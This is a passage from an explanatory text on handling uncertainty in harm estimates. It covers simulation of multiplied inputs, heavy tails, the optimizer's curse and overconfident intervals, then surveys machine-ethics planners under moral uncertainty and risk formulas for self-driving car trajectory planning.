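Multiplying the three lowest values together, and then the three highest, gives a range from 0.3 to 300, a thousandfold span. The simulation gives a 90% range from about 1.3 to 70, a 54-fold span. The simulated range is narrower because the three inputs are rarely extreme in the same direction at once. The chance that all three fall in their bottom 5% is one in 8,000. The range from 0.3 to 300 would contain about 99.6% of the results, so a company that called it a 90% range would overstate its uncertainty.

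One reader of *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* asked why the model needed simulation, since its result is essentially a product of several uncertain quantities. The cage example doesn't need it. The variances of independent logarithms add, so the spread on the logarithmic scale grows by a factor of √3, and the range spans a factor of 10^√3, or about 54. The averages of independent inputs multiply, which gives an average harm of about 20 units, against a median of 9.5. Simulation becomes useful when the inputs depend on each other or the calculation branches, as when a failed campaign does no good however many hens it might have reached.

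### Correlation and heavy tails

The inputs for the cage probably aren't independent. Crowding may injure more hens and also make each injury worse. Someone who thinks hens feel little may also lower both the severity and the moral weight. If each pair of logarithms has a correlation ρ, the 90% span becomes:

span = 10^√(3(1 + 2ρ))

| Correlation | 90% span |
|---|---|
| −0.25 | 17-fold |
| 0 | 54-fold |
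| 0.5 | 280-fold |
| 1 | 1,000-fold |

Raising the correlation between inputs from zero to 0.5 roughly doubles the average harm, from about 20 to 41 units, even though each input's range stays the same. With perfect correlation, the simulation gives the same span as multiplying the extremes. Drawing each input independently builds in a correlation of zero, whether or not the program's designer considered it.

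The welfare ranges have a similar problem. *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly* objects that the final models mostly put different weights on the same behavioural traits. It finds that a species' published median is fairly close to the share of traits the species shows multiplied by its probability of sentience. If so, agreement among the models is weak evidence that they are right, because a trait unrelated to pain would bias them all.

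A 90% range can also leave out most of the expected harm when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, enormous values contribute much of its average. Suppose the cages also carry a 1% chance of spreading a disease that does 10,000 units of harm. The 90% range barely changes, from 1.3 to 70 before to 1.3 to 79 after, but the average rises from 20 to about 120, which is outside the range.

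A simulation can miss rarer disasters entirely. If the disease has a one in a million chance of doing 100 million units of harm, the true average is again about 120. Yet about nine in ten simulations of 100,000 draws would contain no outbreak and give an average of 20, while a simulation with exactly one outbreak would give an average of more than 1,000. The designer can run far more draws, or calculate the disaster's expected harm separately and add it to the average for everything else.

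Rethink Priorities gives less weight to extreme outcomes under some worldviews. One of its profiles counts a fund's simulated benefits in full up to the 97.5th percentile and gives progressively less weight to anything above. The organisation acknowledges that this threshold is a judgement call. This discounting is a reasonable precaution against inflated promises, but applying it to harms would be dangerous, because a 1% chance of an epidemic lies entirely within the top 2.5% of outcomes and would be discounted.

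### The optimizer's curse

Even unbiased estimates become misleading when someone picks the most attractive one. In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse. Suppose the egg company compares several cage designs that each do exactly 10 units of harm. Its estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 2. The company chooses the design with the lowest estimate.

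| Number of designs | Average of the lowest estimate | True harm of the chosen design |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 10 |

The design with the lowest estimated harm tends to be the one whose harm the company has underestimated most. Adding options makes the error larger, although each estimate is as accurate as before. A machine that searches through thousands of possible actions for the least harmful one would badly underestimate the harm of the action it chose.

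Poorly studied options also gain an unfair advantage. If one design does 10 units of harm and another does 11, and both estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the worse design has the lower estimate about 24% of the time. If the standard deviation for the worse design is 4, this rises to about 40%. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* reports the same worry from Noah Haber, who argued that GiveWell's method would favour uncertain programmes that looked good by chance.

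The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, which here means a belief about how much harm designs of this kind usually do:

shrunk estimate = prior average + *k* × (estimate − prior average)

*k* = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error, and τ is the standard deviation of the true harms among such designs. Suppose designs average 10 units of harm with τ = 2. An estimate of 7 with σ = 4 shrinks toward the average, to 9.4, while an estimate of 8 with σ = 1 shrinks only to 8.4. The second design now has the lower estimated harm because its original estimate had a smaller error. If all designs do the same harm, τ is zero and every estimate correctly shrinks to 10.

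Shrinking removes the curse completely if the prior and error sizes are right, but it hides real differences if they are wrong. An estimated harm of 16 with an error of 4 shrinks to 11.2, so if a design's true harm is 16, the company will treat it as nearly ordinary until better data arrive. Shrinking too much may cause a charity to miss an outstanding programme, but it may cause a machine to approve a deadly action. Someone also has to decide which past designs are similar enough to supply the prior, and a new kind of cage may have no good precedent.

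Haber proposed that GiveWell should model its inputs as distributions and judge each programme by a low percentile of its benefit, such as the 20th. The equivalent for harm is a high percentile, such as the 80th. The design estimated at 7 with an error of 4 then scores 10.4, and the one estimated at 8 with an error of 1 scores 8.8, so the better-studied design again ranks first. This method needs no prior about other designs, but the penalty for uncertainty depends on an arbitrary choice of percentile, and the score isn't the expected harm.

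One estimate can be more optimistic than another because of who made it, as well as by chance. Rethink Priorities gets some of its data from the funds it compares, and some funds are more self-critical than others. It tries to adjust the figures so that funds don't lose out for being cautious, but concedes that the adjustments are subjective.

### Ranges that are too narrow

This arithmetic assumes that a 90% range contains the truth nine times in ten. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, report that people's 90% ranges typically contain it only about half the time. They asked information technology professionals and students at a Californian university for ranges on questions about the technology industry and about the university, so that each group was expert on one topic and novice on the other. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth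 but were also narrower, so they contained the truth no more often than the novices' ranges did.

Other studies found similar gaps. For *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Alpert and Raiffa asked students for ranges that should have missed the truth 2% of the time, but the ranges missed it about 43% of the time. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 stock-market forecasts from American financial executives, whose 80% ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time. The 36% figure is a little uncertain because executives who forecast the same quarter all miss together when the market crashes, but the shortfall is too large to dismiss.

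Simulation passes this overconfidence straight through to the result. Suppose the company's three ranges for the cage have the right midpoints but contain the truth only half the time. The real standard deviation of each logarithm is then about 2.4 times what the company assumed. Its 54-fold range for the harm would also contain the truth only half the time, and an honest 90% range would span about 17,000-fold. The average harm would rise from 20 units to about 750, because the wider distributions have much longer upper tails. (That last figure leans heavily on the log-normal shape, which few people would trust so far from the middle.)

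Rethink Priorities acknowledges that it has no independent way to check its welfare-range estimates. If the true number of injured hens keeps falling outside a forecaster's 90% ranges, the company can widen the next ones, but it can't correct a chicken's welfare range or Sweeney's moral weights this way. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, praises the project as the most comprehensive of its kind but thinks many effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do the most good, put too much confidence in its ranges.

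### False precision

The median moral weight of 0.332 for chickens rests on guesses about which traits matter and how much, though it looks like a measurement. Critics worry that such numbers give guesses undue authority. The published range for pigs runs from almost no weight to slightly more than a person's, which seems wide enough to support almost any policy towards them.

Rethink Priorities calls the estimates placeholders and states its own conclusions less precisely. If pleasure and pain are all that matter for welfare and the animals are sentient, it is 65% confident that the welfare ranges of people and the farmed vertebrates it studied are within a factor of ten of each other. This is more useful than an estimate given to three decimal places, and it leaves a 35% chance that the gap is larger.

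The organisation also accepts that a precise split of donations can create false confidence, since many nearby splits are probably just as defensible. But a fund has to send each dollar somewhere, and a range doesn't specify where. It adds that people who refuse to use numbers still make trade-offs, only less openly. A "small" chance of success might mean 1% or 0.001%, which differ by a factor of a thousand. Once the figure is written down, other people can dispute it and see how changing it affects the answer.

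This is a good defence of choosing one split, but it doesn't show that the range of inputs is wide enough. The Donor Compass is a quiz that runs a version of the model on a donor's own views. A commenter on the launch announcement pointed out that the quiz's lowest nonzero weight for shrimp was 0.1% of a person's. Weighting by neuron count would make it about one millionth, a thousand times lower. The organisation replied that it had kept the quiz simple on purpose and that an advanced mode accepts other weights.

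If a donor averages over possible moral weights, adding very low values has a limited effect. Someone who splits her belief equally between 0.03 and one millionth gets an average of about 0.015, half the higher figure. She would have to be about 90% confident in the lower value to bring the average down to a tenth of the higher figure. The result therefore depends mostly on how much confidence she gives the higher weight, and counting traits or neurons cannot determine that confidence.

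The choice matters in practice because interventions for shrimp and insects can affect enormous numbers of animals. Rethink Priorities warns that small changes in the weights for invertebrates can substantially shift the money going to animal welfare. It is still preparing a detailed analysis of how much the recommended split depends on its inputs. Without that analysis, donors can't easily tell whether the defensible splits differ by a few percentage points or by half the budget.

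## Planners that weigh uncertain outcomes under several moral theories

Rethink Priorities' model can give each of its 14 worldviews a share of influence over how to split the money. A machine that must choose a single action can't split that action among theories, and some moral theories don't produce a score to average. A ban on theft, for example, only sorts actions by whether they break it. Several researchers have therefore designed systems that keep the theories separate and compare the options under each one.

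### Judging a choice from its possible outcomes

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed hypothetical retrospection, in which the decision maker imagines each way things could turn out and asks whether she could still defend her choice, given what she knew when she made it. In one of his examples, she can take an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. If she tosses the coin and loses, she can still defend the choice because she had an even chance of something far better than an apple. If she takes the apple, she can't defend passing up that chance, so she should toss the coin.

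Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned this procedure into a program. For every possible outcome of every option, the program generates an argument that the option was acceptable. It then checks whether any argument "attacks" an argument for a rival option, which requires a yes to two questions:

1. Did the rival's outcome violate a moral principle that this outcome did not?
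2. Did the rival option have a higher probability of violating that principle in the first place?

For a utilitarian theory, the questions are whether this outcome has more utility and whether this option had more expected utility. The second question protects people who took a reasonable risk and were unlucky. The program looks for an option with no outcome open to attack. If there is none, it picks the option with the lowest "non-acceptability", the total probability of its outcomes open to attack.

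Kolker and colleagues illustrate this with a company that can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. Suppose, with invented values, that the beauty product is worth 1 unit of good, a working drug 10 and failed research 0, so the research has an expected value of 5. The argument from successful research attacks the argument for the beauty product because both its outcome (10) and its expected value (5) are higher than 1. The beauty product has a better outcome than failed research, but the argument for it can't attack the argument from failed research because the beauty product's expected value is lower. The company should do the research, and can defend that choice even if the drug fails.

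### The library test

The 2023 program's test case is a university library system. A student starts revising the night before a test, and the system detects that all the other students have borrowed the same book. Recommending the book would help her but would use the other students' data without their consent.

If the system recommends the book, she has a 60% chance of using it. She has a 70% chance of passing with the book and a 30% chance without it, so a recommendation raises her chance of passing from 30% to 54%. There is a 5% chance that the other students find out. The expected values below use these probabilities and count a pass as 1.

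| What counts | Recommend | Ignore | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing only | 0.54 | 0.30 | recommend |
| Others finding out counts −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | recommend |
| Others finding out counts −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | ignore |
| Passing, plus a ban on misusing data | every outcome open to attack | open to attack if she fails (70%) | ignore |

In the first three tests, the program chose the option with the higher expected value, as it always will when its only theory is a utilitarian one with a single scale. The second question protects the option with the highest expected value from attack. Any option with a lower expected value is open to attack because at least one of its outcomes is worse than the best outcome of the top option. Kolker and colleagues present hypothetical retrospection as an improvement on maximising expected utility, but with one such theory it reaches the same decision and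 changes only the explanation. The decisions can differ with several theories, as in the fourth test.

The program can also rank harms and benefits in strict classes, so that anything in a higher class outweighs everything below it. This causes the same problem as the two levels in Sweeney's conscience calculator. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that such a ranking could justify giving up a lifetime's supply of apples for a tiny chance of the holiday.

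### Replacing 50% with a range

A company rarely knows that a drug has exactly a 50% chance of success. With the values above, research has the higher expected value if the chance of success is above 10%. The table shows which arguments still hold for three ranges of that chance.

| Chance of success | Beauty product | Successful research | Failed research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | fails | survives | survives |
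| 2% to 8% | survives | survives | fails |
| 5% to 60% | survives only at 10% or below | survives | survives only at 10% or above |

A range from 40% to 60% does not change the result, because all of it lies above 10%. If the range is 5% to 60%, the result depends on how the program treats an attack that works for only some of the probabilities. If an attack must work across the whole range, no attack succeeds and both options are acceptable. If it only has to work somewhere in the range, the beauty product is always open to attack, while the research is open to attack only if it fails, so the company would do the research. Under the worst-case rule, the company would choose the beauty product, because the expected value of research could be as low as 0.5.

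Non-acceptability also jumps at the threshold. Research has a non-acceptability of zero if its chance of success is 10.1%, but about 90% if the chance is 9.9%, although its expected value hardly changes. The score can therefore make a close decision look clear-cut. The library's third test has the same problem. The choice is "ignore" if the chance of the other students finding out is 5%, but "recommend" if it is below 4.8%.

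Neither version of the system properly handles imprecise probabilities. The 2023 program accepts verbal estimates and links them to ranges from a table by Sherman Kent, who studied the wording of intelligence reports. "Probable" means 75%, give or take 12 points, and "chances about even" has a margin of 10 points. But Kolker and colleagues give no rule for comparing two ranges that overlap, and they use single numbers in the library case. They also say the program doesn't address uncertainty about the utilities. The 2025 version uses a single number for the probability of each step.

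### From single actions to plans

The 2025 version chooses whole plans instead of single actions. It extends the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in steps. The model lists the possible situations, the actions available and the probability that each action leads from one situation to another. Normally, each step also earns a numerical reward. The Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process replaces this reward with several moral considerations, which can take different forms, such as a sum of utilities or a record of whether the plan has any chance of breaking the law.

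The people responsible for the system choose and rank the theories, and can rank some equally. If a theory favours a plan, it blocks attacks on that plan from lower-ranked theories.

The planner searches in two stages, first for plans worth considering and then for the most defensible one:

1. It starts from the initial situation, with a rough guess of how well a plan could do under each consideration.
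2. It works back from later steps to earlier ones and calculates a set of scores for each possible plan, with one score per consideration.
3. It drops any plan that costs more than the budget. It also drops any plan that another one matches on every consideration and beats on at least one.
4. It explores the situations that the remaining plans could lead to, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to explore and the scores settle.
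5. It lists every way that each remaining plan could turn out, runs the arguments and chooses the plan with the lowest non-acceptability. If there is a tie, it takes the cheapest.

The budget is for systems that also have ordinary goals. Without a budget, an ethical investment program might give to charity until the business went bankrupt. Step 3 is risky when the inputs are uncertain, because the planner drops a plan that scores slightly worse on every consideration even if the difference is well within the error of the estimates.

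The test case is a dilemma from the philosophical literature. Hal, who has diabetes, has lost his insulin and may die before his next delivery. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to take it, and she may need it herself. In the experiments, the delivery is 200 minutes away, and the planner works in 10-minute steps. At each step, Hal has a 60% chance of dying if he has no insulin, and Carla has a 10% chance of dying if he has taken hers. If he goes to her house, he has a 20% chance of being caught. He can also leave money as compensation.

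| Theories | Chosen plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, ranked equally | steal | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare ranked first | steal | 0 |
| Carla's welfare ranked first | wait | 0 |
| Both equally, plus a ban on stealing | steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a ban on stealing without compensation, with Carla's welfare second | steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

Kolker and colleagues suggest that the 0.109 probably comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, but their other results point to Carla's welfare instead. When Hal's welfare ranks first, the planner chooses a plan with the same expected utilities, but the figure falls to zero because Carla's theory can no longer attack it. They also say that compensation partly restores acceptability, but that run also ranked Carla's welfare below Hal's, so the difference between 0.147 and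 0.237 may not be due to compensation alone.

The experiments vary the theories but keep every probability fixed, so they don't show how much the advice depends on the 60% or the 10%. It could depend on them heavily. With Hal's and Carla's welfare ranked equally, their expected losses total 10.03 units if Hal steals and 10.21 if he waits, so a planner that simply added the two losses would choose stealing by a margin of less than 2%.

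Each run covered 286 combinations of situation and time and took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. But the number of ways a plan can turn out may grow exponentially, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the method only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. Repeating the search for many values of each probability would multiply the computation.

### Dividing influence by credence

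Someone who finds one theory only somewhat more plausible than another can't express that by ranking them. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give each theory a credence, or degree of belief that it is right, and the credences add up to 1. They trained software agents by trial and error on small grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts or stops it in a way that harms others.

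The simplest method multiplies each theory's score for an action by the credence in that theory and adds the results. But a utilitarian theory might count people harmed, while a deontological theory, which judges actions by rules and duties, has no natural unit for its scores. Multiplying one theory's scores by a thousand would give it a thousand times the influence. Ecoffet and Lehman want a theory's influence to depend only on its credence.

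The first method, Nash voting, gives each theory a sub-program that casts votes from a fixed budget. If there is only one decision, each sub-program puts all its votes on the action its theory ranks highest. The theory with the higher credence therefore always wins, however many people are on the track, and the agent never chooses a compromise.

Their second method, variance voting, puts the theories on a common scale by adjusting for how much each one's scores vary:

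score(*a*) = Σᵢ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(*a*) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory *i*, and Qᵢ(*a*) is the expected value of action *a* under it. μᵢ is the theory's average over the available actions, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its scores. Suppose there are ten people on the track:

| Action | Utilitarian value | Deontological value |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
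| Divert it towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 |

If the formula is applied to this decision alone, the agent diverts the trolley for any credence in utilitarianism between about 23% and 88%. (Ecoffet and Lehman's agents average the spread over all the situations they may meet, so their limits would differ.) A designer who can't justify an exact credence may therefore still be able to justify the action. The designer can easily check whether the action changes with the credences, because changing them doesn't require retraining the agents.

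Under variance voting, adding an irrelevant option can change the agent's choice. If the agent can only divert the trolley towards one person or let it hit ten, the formula favours diverting it whenever the credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Adding a "doomsday" action that harms 300 people and is the worst option under both theories raises the required credence to about 77%, because it stretches the utilitarian scale so much that the difference between one victim and ten almost vanishes. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any voting system without randomness must sometimes let an irrelevant option change the result, let one voter dictate the result, or sometimes choose an option that every voter ranks below another.

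Credences and confidence levels are easy to confuse because both are percentages. The 95% in a confidence interval is how often the method would produce an interval containing the true value over repeated samples. A credence of 60% in utilitarianism is a degree of belief that the theory is true. It cannot be checked for calibration, because there are no repeated samples in which utilitarianism is sometimes true and sometimes false, and it does not give a range for the harm.

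A machine may need both a range for the harm and a credence in each moral theory. Suppose a nursing-home robot has 60% credence in a theory that puts the harm of walking a resident to the toilet between 0.1 and 0.6, and 40% in one that puts it between 0.3 and 0.9. If the two theories measure harm on the same scale, the weighted average harm is between 0.18 and 0.72. If the credence in the first theory could be anything from 40% to 80%, the range widens to between 0.14 and 0.78.

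### When one theory swamps the rest

If the theories do share a scale, weighting them by credence can let a theory that almost nobody believes determine every decision. Philosophers call this fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. It can see one person in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home.

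The robot's utilitarian theory counts expected deaths, so it gives −1 to entering the left room and −2 to entering the right. Its deontological theory treats rescuing someone in plain danger as close to an absolute duty, and gives −10,000 to the left room and −1,000 to the right. With 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in deontology, the totals are:

- Left room: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99
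- Right room: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98

The robot enters the right room, against the theory in which it has 99% credence. It would do so for any credence in deontology above about 1 in 9,000, so narrowing a range of, say, 0.1% to 5% for that credence would not change the decision. Nor would a better estimate of the chance that the four are at home. On the utilitarian view, the right room is better when that chance is below 25%, but the robot enters it even if they are certain to be there.

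Szabo and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. For any initial set of theories and actions, someone can add theories with arbitrarily small total credence that determine how the actions are ranked. The worst-case rule, applied across theories, is just as vulnerable.

Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives. The first trims the most extreme scores for each action, up to a set share of the credence at each end, and averages the rest. If the share is 10%, the deontological scores drop out and the robot enters the left room. The second uses the median score, which also sends the robot left. The median avoids fanaticism completely, but a theory with more than half the credence then determines every choice, however high the stakes are under the other theories. They lean towards moderate trimming.

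A small credence may deserve more weight than this. An egg company, for example, should still worry about a 1% chance that cages will start an epidemic. But people can count the victims of an epidemic, whereas the −10,000 only represents how strongly the duty binds. A designer who used −10 and −1 instead would keep the theory's ranking of the rooms but send the robot left.

### Leaving the objective uncertain

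Peter Eckersley, who was director of research at the non-profit Partnership on AI, argued that systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't combine their objectives into one complete ranking. His paper *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* starts from proofs that some sets of appealing moral principles are contradictory. In the simplest pattern, one principle ranks A above B, another ranks B above C, and a third ranks C above A, so no consistent ranking can satisfy all three.

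He considers two ways to build this conflict into a machine. One is a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of options unranked. At least two of the three pairs must stay unranked, because ranking any two would also determine the ranking of the third. The other is to assign probabilities to different rankings, such as a 70% probability that A is better than B. Since every consistent ranking breaks at least one of the three principles, the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 100%, so at least one of them must be a third or more. In general, at least one principle in a cycle of *n* has a probability of 1/*n* or more of being broken, and better data can't reduce this minimum.

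One decision rule Eckersley suggests is to take the action most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise to ask a person. Like Sweeney's rule for overlapping ranges, it has the fault of ignoring how much worse the action might be if it isn't the best.

Interviewed for the MIT Technology Review article *Giving algorithms a sense of uncertainty could make them more ethical*, he proposed that the machine could offer people several options and explain the trade-offs. A medical system might present one treatment that maximises the patient's life span, another that minimises suffering and a third that minimises cost. This leaves the moral weights to people, which makes sense when they have time to think, but a night-duty robot can't use this approach when a resident is already on her feet.

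The menu still needs a way to handle factual uncertainty. If one treatment offers two to nine more years of life and another offers four to six, which one "maximises life span" depends on the rule for comparing ranges. A system that showed only its best estimates would have chosen that rule before the doctor saw the menu. Eckersley also warns that people often miss important ethical principles and don't question decision-support tools enough.

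### Combining harms, theories and people

These designs differ in what they combine. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of combination. Its example is a program that must decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", the Vietnam War photograph of a naked child.

Value aggregation combines harms and benefits, such as the child's dignity and the photograph's importance as a historical record. Uncertainty aggregation combines possible circumstances and moral theories, since it may be unclear who will see the post or which theory is right. Social aggregation combines people's views, such as those of users who disagree about whether to remove the post.

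Their formula for the second kind gives a probability to every pairing of a circumstance with a theory, multiplies it by the value of the action in that pairing and adds up the results. This allows facts and theories to depend on each other. But, as with the formula from Upreti and colleagues, the total mixes doubt about the facts with doubt about the theories, so a designer should also calculate the result for each theory separately.

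Baum and Slavkovik's main claim is that asking people what they want can't replace the other two kinds of combination. Someone still has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and which voting rule to use. Anyone who votes to keep the photograph has also already weighed dignity against history privately.

Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that designers could set credences by surveying the people affected. The credences would then reflect how many people hold each view. If 30% of a town believes that stealing is always wrong, a machine could reasonably give that view 30% of the influence as a matter of fairness, but that doesn't mean the view has a 30% chance of being true.

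Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, tried to estimate people's moral commitments from their choices. They used data from 51,122 people who had answered all 13 dilemmas in the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. They scored each person on six principles, such as saving the most human lives, saving the most years of life and punishing illegal behaviour. The score for a principle is the percentage of the person's choices that clearly fit it. They then used the scores to simulate a "moral parliament" under three voting methods, including the Borda count, which gives an option points according to how highly each voter ranks it.

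The Borda count appeared to work well on average, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers worded the principles. To count years of life, for example, they assumed that children were 10, adults 35 and older people 60, and that everyone would live to 85. These assumptions made a child count three times as much as an older person.

Thirteen answers are also very few. If eight of someone's 13 choices fit a principle, the score is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 82%. The interval estimates how often the person's choices would fit the principle in similar dilemmas, not the probability that the principle is right. The scores also don't show how the person divides belief among the principles, because one choice can fit several of them. Sparing four adults instead of one saves more beings, more human lives and more years of life, so someone who considers only the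 number of people saved would score highly on all three principles.

Kuilman and colleagues conclude that forming credences well remains "notoriously difficult" and that designers should solve this and other problems before relying on such voting systems. Some people would go further and say that machines can't form good credences at all. A machine can learn how moral opinions are distributed, but no observation would show it whether utilitarianism is true. Observation can't settle this for people either, so the objection applies equally to a designer who sets a credence of 60%, although the designer can give reasons for the figure and revise it in response to a better argument.

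## Self-driving cars: collision probability multiplied by injury severity

Harm estimates are easier to test than credences in moral theories when many records exist, as they do for traffic accidents. A self-driving car's planning software estimates the chance of hitting each road user in the next few seconds and, in some designs, multiplies it by the expected severity of the injury.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that shares this risk among road users according to stated moral principles. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2023, and later researchers have both borrowed its formulas and criticised it. At every time step, the planner does the following:

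1. It generates many candidate trajectories, each of which is a path with a speed at every point.
2. For each candidate, it predicts where the other road users will be and calculates the probability of hitting each of them at each moment.
3. It multiplies each probability by the estimated harm of that collision and keeps the highest product as that person's risk.
4. It rules out candidates that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless there are no others.
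5. It scores the remaining candidates on risk, progress and comfort, drives the first step of the best one and starts again.

### From a predicted position to a collision probability

A neural network predicts the most likely position of each road user at each moment, with a bell-shaped spread around it. The planner then adds up the probability of all the positions in which the two shapes would overlap:

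p(*t*) = ∬ f(*x*, *y*) d*x* d*y*, over all positions that mean a collision at time *t*

Suppose the car passes a cyclist with a gap of 1 metre, and the network's prediction of the cyclist's sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.43 metres. The cyclist would have to drift 2.33 standard deviations towards the car to touch it, which has a probability of about 1%, though this figure depends heavily on the standard deviation.

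| Standard deviation of the cyclist's position | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|
| 0.40 m | 0.6% |
| 0.43 m | 1.0% |
| 0.50 m | 2.3% |
| 0.60 m | 4.8% |

The planner therefore keeps the uncertainty about position but uses the network's estimate of its size as given. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) tried the same network, WaleNet, in their own simulations. They found that it often made physically impossible predictions, and that these were overconfident, especially for the first moments ahead. When a prediction exceeded an acceleration limit, they replaced it with a simpler one that assumes a constant speed and rate of turn.

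Geisslinger and colleagues also leave out errors in detecting other road users and in controlling the car. They acknowledge that their risk model covers only the uncertainty in predicting what other people will do.

### From impact speed to injury

The harm estimate starts with how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed. For road user A, hit by road user B, this change is:

Δv = *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2*v*_A*v*_B cos α)

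Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. If a 1,500 kg car at 13 metres per second (47 km/h) hits a cyclist from behind, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 100 kg and are moving at 5 metres per second, the cyclist's speed changes by 7.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5.

A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1, turns this change into a harm:

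H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to American crash records, with one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The last coefficient depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. H is the probability of an injury rated "serious" or worse on a standard medical scale. The team deliberately avoids judging whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, but the curve still implies moral weights, because it counts every injury rated "serious" or worse as 1, whether a broken thigh or a death, and every lesser injury as 0.

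The planner treats the coefficients as fixed numbers, although any regression on a sample of crashes gives them standard errors. In an illustrative example for cyclists, not based on crash data, c₀ is 3.5 with a standard error of 0.6, c₁ is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.08, and c_area is zero. At a speed change of 7.5, the exponent is 0.5 and H is 38%.

The two errors tend to move together, because a line that starts lower has to climb more steeply to pass through the same data. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the exponent is:

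√(0.6² + (7.5 × 0.08)² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 7.5 × 0.08) = 0.38

The 95% confidence interval for the cyclist's chance of serious injury then runs from 22% to 56%. A designer who had the standard errors but not the correlation, and treated the errors as independent, would get a range from 10% to 76%.

### Does the car choose a different path?

*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives the example of a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right puts more risk on the cyclist, and moving left puts more on the people in the car. Suppose keeping right brings a 1% chance of hitting the cyclist. Keeping left brings a 2% chance of hitting the truck, and that collision would have a 15% chance of seriously injuring someone in the car. Holding the truck figures fixed isolates the effect of the cyclist's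 injury curve.

| Cyclist's chance of serious injury if hit | Risk if the car keeps right | Risk if it keeps left | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (low end) | 0.0022 | 0.0030 | right |
| 38% (estimate) | 0.0038 | 0.0030 | left |
| 56% (high end) | 0.0056 | 0.0030 | left |

The better path changes if the cyclist's chance of injury is below 30%. If the designer assumes that the errors in the coefficients follow a bell-shaped distribution, the probability of this is about 18%.

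But the average over that distribution is 38.1%, compared with 37.8% from the fixed coefficients, so a planner that minimises expected harm still keeps left. Fixing the coefficients has little effect on the estimate here because the curve is nearly straight at this speed.

Using fixed coefficients is a bigger problem if the planner is meant to be cautious. Suppose the chance of hitting the truck is 3%, so that keeping left has a risk of 0.0045. With fixed coefficients, the car keeps right because the risk is 0.0038. Under the worst-case rule it would keep left, because the risk to the cyclist could be as high as 0.0056. A maximum acceptable risk of 0.005 has the same problem, since the estimated risk of keeping right is below the limit but the top of its range is above it.

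If both paths threaten the same cyclist at the same impact speed, an error in the injury curve doesn't affect the comparison between them, just as the weight given to a fall didn't affect the delivery robot's choice between pavements. Even when the error does affect the comparison, the spread of the predicted position may matter more. The highest injury estimate is 2.5 times the lowest, while a true standard deviation of 0.60 metres instead of 0.43 would raise the risk nearly fivefold.

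### Sharing out the risk

Once every road user has a risk R, the planner combines the risks using four principles:

| Principle | Cost |
|---|---|
| Bayes (low overall risk) | J_B = the average of all the risks |
| Equality | J_E = the average difference in risk between two road users |
| Maximin (protecting the worst-off) | J_M = (the greatest harm H)^γ, with γ at least 1 |
| Responsibility | J_R = Σ *r*ᵢRᵢ, with *r*ᵢ from 0 to just below 1 |

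J_risk = *w*_B J_B + *w*_E J_E + *w*_M J_M − *w*_B J_R

The last term, J_R, gives less weight to the risk of people who created the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. Drivers of heavy vehicles always carry a little responsibility. As printed, the formula divides J_B by the number of road users but leaves J_R undivided. With five road users, it would therefore reward the planner for endangering anyone whose responsibility is above 0.2, which is the opposite of what Geisslinger and colleagues intend. Dividing both terms by the same number fixes this.

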